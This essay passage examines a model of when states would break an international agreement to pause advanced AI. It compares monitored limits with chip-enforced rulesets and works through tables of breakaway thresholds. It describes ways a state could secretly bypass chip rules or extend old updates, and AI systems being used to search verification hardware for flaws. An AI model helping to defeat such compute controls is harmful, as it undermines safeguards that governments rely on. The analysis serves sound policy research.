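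Aarne and Petrie's example sets $U(W)$ at 1.5 and $P(\text{doom})$ at 0.1. Breaking away is then worth $1.35 \times P(W \mid D)$, and the agreement holds as long as $P(W \mid D)$ is below $1/1.35$, or about 0.74. If winning is worth 2 and the risk stays the same, the threshold falls to $1/1.8$, or about 0.56. Two equal rivals that started racing at the same moment would each have a 0.5 chance of winning, so a small head start could then be enough to make breaking away worthwhile.

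The value of 1.5 for $U(W)$ is a compromise. A state that valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their size would put it between 2 and 10, while a state content with what it has would put it near 1. Aarne and Petrie base their risk figure on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median answer was at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They use a higher figure because those answers allowed for the possibility that countries would coordinate.

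| Value of winning, $U(W)$ | Threshold at 5% risk | Threshold at 10% risk | Threshold at 30% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.36 |

Every threshold in the bottom row is below 0.5. A state that valued victory this highly would break away even if its rival responded instantly, so faster detection could not preserve the agreement.

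The paper also gives a level of risk above which the agreement holds however likely the first state is to win. It prints the condition as $P(\text{doom}) > 1/U(W)$, which appears to be a misprint. Setting $P(W \mid D)$ to 1 in the inequality gives

$$P(\text{doom}) > 1 - \frac{1}{U(W)}.$$

For $U(W) = 1.5$ the correct figure is 33 per cent, but the printed formula gives 67. The two formulas agree when $U(W)$ is 2, but for larger prizes the printed one understates the risk needed to make the agreement secure. At $U(W) = 4$ it gives 25 per cent, when the inequality requires 75.

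*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, supports the correction. In its model, a state that builds while its rival pauses is certain to finish first. Suppose catastrophe is $k$ times as bad as victory is good, both measured against the status quo in which nobody builds. The state then prefers to pause once the risk of catastrophe exceeds $1/(1+k)$. In Aarne and Petrie's example, victory adds 0.5 to the status quo and catastrophe subtracts 1, so $k$ is 2 and the threshold is again one third.

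### One state free while the others remain bound

In a verification-based agreement, the state that stayed in the agreement can respond as soon as it learns of the break, which keeps $P(W \mid D)$ close to 0.5. A ruleset is supposed to prevent the break altogether, but if one state secretly finds a way around the rules, its rivals' chips will still enforce them. The rivals would have to find their own bypass, starting later.

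The procedure for changing the rules could make this worse. In the basic version that Aarne and Petrie describe, all the major states must sign each update to the chips' rules. An update expires after about three months, and a chip without a current one locks down. A state that had freed its own chips could refuse to sign any update, which would prevent its rivals from relaxing the rules on their chips and eventually cause those chips to stop working.

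Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a majority of the signatories, or just one, extend an existing update. This would keep the rivals' chips running, but under the old rules. But if one signature is enough, a state can agree to stricter rules, secretly extend the old ones, and keep running some of its data centres under them.

An agreement could instead allow the remaining states to lift the limits on their own chips after another state breaks it. But if either of two rivals could do this alone, either could also use it to leave the agreement, and the ruleset would bind them no more firmly than monitoring does. A third country could hold the deciding signature, but both rivals would have to trust it to sign within days if they needed a release and to refuse otherwise.

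Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that major powers might not join at all, because they fear being the only side still bound. Finke expects governments to want the freedom to leave, and a ruleset would deny them that.

### A sudden collapse with every chip free

The case for rulesets is that they slow a state's exit from an agreement. If an agreement that is only monitored fails, each side can turn its large stock of unrestricted chips to forbidden work on the same day. Under a ruleset, a state that cannot bypass the restrictions has to leave gradually, by making new chips without them, which gives the others time to react. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the first part of the same series, adds that a ruleset would extend the agreement's guarantees into the future. A ruleset could also adapt to new dangers without a new treaty each time.

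Unused software can also pile up during a pause. Forethought points out that under Plan A, companies would publish their new algorithms and an international consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use. A state that left the agreement could start using all the banned algorithms at once.

In Aarne and Petrie's model, a more dangerous collapse makes the agreement more stable, because breaking away becomes less attractive. If the risk of catastrophe increases from 10 to 30 per cent, the threshold for $U(W) = 2$ rises from 0.56 to 0.71. But a more stable agreement is not necessarily safer. Suppose one agreement has a 5 per cent chance of collapsing into a race that is 50 per cent likely to end in catastrophe, and another has a 10 per cent chance of collapsing into a race with a 15 per cent risk. The first is less likely to fail, but its overall risk of catastrophe is 2.5 per cent,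 compared with 1.5 per cent for the second.

Suspicion can also bring down an agreement that passes the test. With $U(W) = 1.5$, a 10 per cent risk and $P(W \mid D) = 0.7$, leaving first is worth about 0.95, so each state prefers to stay if it is sure the other will stay. A state whose rival leaves first gets only about 0.41, so it does better to leave first if it thinks there is more than a 9 per cent chance that the rival is about to leave. With $P(W \mid D)$ at 0.6, that threshold rises to 41 per cent. Monitoring can show that a rival is complying now, but gives little evidence of whether it plans to leave. A ruleset reduces this fear as long as nobody suspects a secret bypass.

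### The model applied to an open break

Aarne and Petrie treat breaking away as something the other side must detect, and in their model the chance of winning, $P(W \mid D)$, depends heavily on how long detection takes. An open break needs no detection, so the first state's chance of winning depends on how well it has prepared, how many usable chips each side has, and how quickly the others can follow.

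A state that chooses when to break out can have its data, code and engineers ready. A two-week head start would be only about 4 per cent of a year-long race, but it could decide the race if both sides had enough chips to finish in two weeks.

When limits are only monitored, each side can use all its chips, so a state with twice as many as its rival might have much better than even odds of winning, even if both started on the same day. If the chips enforce a ruleset, a state without a bypass would have to rely on old chips and any unrestricted ones it could make at home.

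Suppose a state has a 60 per cent chance of winning if it openly breaks monitored limits. If it breaks away from a ruleset, its chance is 20 per cent without a bypass and 95 per cent with one. The table gives the value of breaking away at a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, where staying is worth 1.

| Agreement | $U(W) = 1.5$ | $U(W) = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored limits | 0.81 (holds) | 1.08 (fails) |
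| Ruleset, no bypass | 0.27 (holds) | 0.36 (holds) |
| Ruleset, one state has a bypass | 1.28 (fails) | 1.71 (fails) |

With the smaller prize, monitored limits hold, but the ruleset fails as soon as one state finds a bypass. If the chance of that were 5 per cent each year, it would be about 40 per cent over ten years. With the larger prize, the monitored agreement fails at once, while the ruleset lasts until someone finds a bypass. Aarne and Petrie's preference for monitoring therefore depends on governments placing only a moderate value on winning. The ruleset is better against a government that expects AI to bring lasting dominance, because such a government would value winning much more.

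### Would the other side follow?

Monitored limits also hold only if a complying state is willing to drop its own limits when its rival does, and a state may be free to do so but unwilling. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* recounts that the United States left the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, citing Russian violations, and that Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer keep to the limits. The United States had first publicly accused Russia in 2014, five years before it left. It could wait that long because a few more Russian missiles were unlikely to decide the contest between the two countries.

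With AI, a government may hold back because it fears the race itself. Gan found that a leader may prefer to stay paused, even while its rival advances, if it thinks a race would probably end in catastrophe.

A different model gives a similar result. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to pause or race. Racing improves a state's chance of winning against a paused rival, but a racing state that wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Suppose the contest is winner-takes-all, there is little uncertainty about the technology, and the leader would have a 90 per cent chance of winning if both sides took full precautions. By the paper's formulas, the leader then pauses even against a racing rival once catastrophe is about as bad as victory is good. The laggard keeps racing against a paused leader until catastrophe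 is about 3.7 times as bad as victory is good. Between these values, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

The leader can accept this partly because "pausing" in the model means developing AI with maximum safety, and the leader would still have about a two-in-three chance of winning. A leader that had stopped altogether would have more reason to restart. Even so, a laggard that expected no response could gain by openly breaking a monitored agreement.

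If the rival stays paused, $P(W \mid D)$ approaches 1. With $U(W) = 1.5$, the agreement then holds only if the state that broke away faces a risk of catastrophe above 33 per cent. That state can also reduce the risk, because without competition it has time to be careful. Aarne and Petrie concede that their model leaves out the option of giving up some of a lead for safety.

The more dangerous a race would be, the less attractive it is to break away, but the less believable the rival's threat to follow becomes. A working ruleset does not depend on that threat, because the chips block forbidden work whether or not anyone is willing to race. Governments that most fear a race therefore have the strongest reason to want limits enforced by chips.

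### A decisive act within hours

Aarne and Petrie prefer monitoring, with one exception. Monitored agreements would become unstable if a state could gain a decisive advantage, or do catastrophic damage, by breaking the rules on a large scale for a short time. They reasoned that with monitoring in nearly real time, the state would have to finish very quickly, perhaps within hours. In April 2025 they did not find this scenario particularly plausible.

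Rapid AI progress since then has weakened that judgement. By September 2026, the proposal for a two-to-three-year breakout margin put fully self-improving AI only one to two years away. A fleet of a million chips could also finish a large training run within hours, and a state that already had a dangerous model would not need to train one. Winning within hours still looks unlikely, because the state would have to turn the model's abilities into power over its rival before the rival could act. New weapons take time to build, but a cyberattack requires no manufacturing, and Aarne and Petrie themselves find it hard to predict whether AI could shift the military balance without new equipment.

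A standard of hours may also be wrong, because it assumes that other governments respond as soon as they learn of a violation. If they need three weeks to agree and restart their own programmes, a violation that takes two weeks to carry out would be finished before they respond. Under Plan A, software progress would stay paused at the brink of an intelligence explosion while chips accumulated, and Forethought worries that a secret project starting from that point could reach superintelligence within a week. If the break were announced, other states would have the whole week to respond, but most governments take longer than that to make much smaller decisions.

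Faster progress is a problem for rulesets too, because AI can search for flaws in the chips' defences. Forethought considers a state that uses millions of AI systems, each as capable as a human expert, to look for weaknesses in the verification equipment. Forethought proposes that AI systems everywhere have guardrails against such work. A government with its own models could try to remove the guardrails, and a single flaw might let it lift the limits on all its chips at once.

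### Unequal rivals and partial breaches

The model assumes two equal states, but Finke cites an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Aarne and Petrie say that, given plausible values, joining could still make sense for a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning the race. Their main example falls just short, because racing would be worth $1.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 = 1.08$ times as much to the leader as the agreement. The leader would join if it put the risk of catastrophe above 17 per cent, or if the laggard offered concessions that made the agreement worth at least 8 per cent more to the leader. It could repeat the calculation at any time and leave if its lead had grown.

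The model also treats losing to a rival as no better than catastrophe, though most governments would rather submit to another state than see everyone die. If losing is worth 0.5 and the risk is 10 per cent, the threshold for $P(W \mid D)$ drops from 0.74 to 0.61 when $U(W) = 1.5$. When $U(W) = 2$, it drops from 0.56 to 0.41, so the agreement would fail even if the rival responded instantly.

But the gap between losing and catastrophe can also be widened by lowering the value of catastrophe. If losing stays at 0 and catastrophe is worth −5, the threshold for $U(W) = 2$ rises to 0.83. The two corrections differ in how bad defeat is compared with the status quo. A government has more reason to gamble on a race if it thinks it could live with defeat, and more reason to stay if it regards extinction as far worse than anything a rival might do.

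Finally, the model treats every breach as a complete exit. In practice, a state might refuse one inspection, or slightly exceed a limit to see what happens, as Iran did from 2019. Under monitored limits, a rival can respond to a small excess with one of its own and stop when the first state does. A ruleset would prevent the excess if someone could write the rule precisely enough for a chip to apply it. This is difficult because the harm often depends on what people do with a result, which a chip cannot observe.

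Aarne and Petrie therefore consider combining chip-enforced limits with monitoring. Chips could block the most dangerous kinds of training, while states checked each other's safety tests for everything else. They also suggest using operating licences within a monitored agreement. Because a government might hide chips and report them lost, one that reported losses could reassure the others by proving that the missing chips would receive no more licences. If each government licensed only its own chips, no rival could shut them down, and if one state bypassed the controls, the others would not remain bound by them. But a government that openly broke away could keep renewing its own licences.
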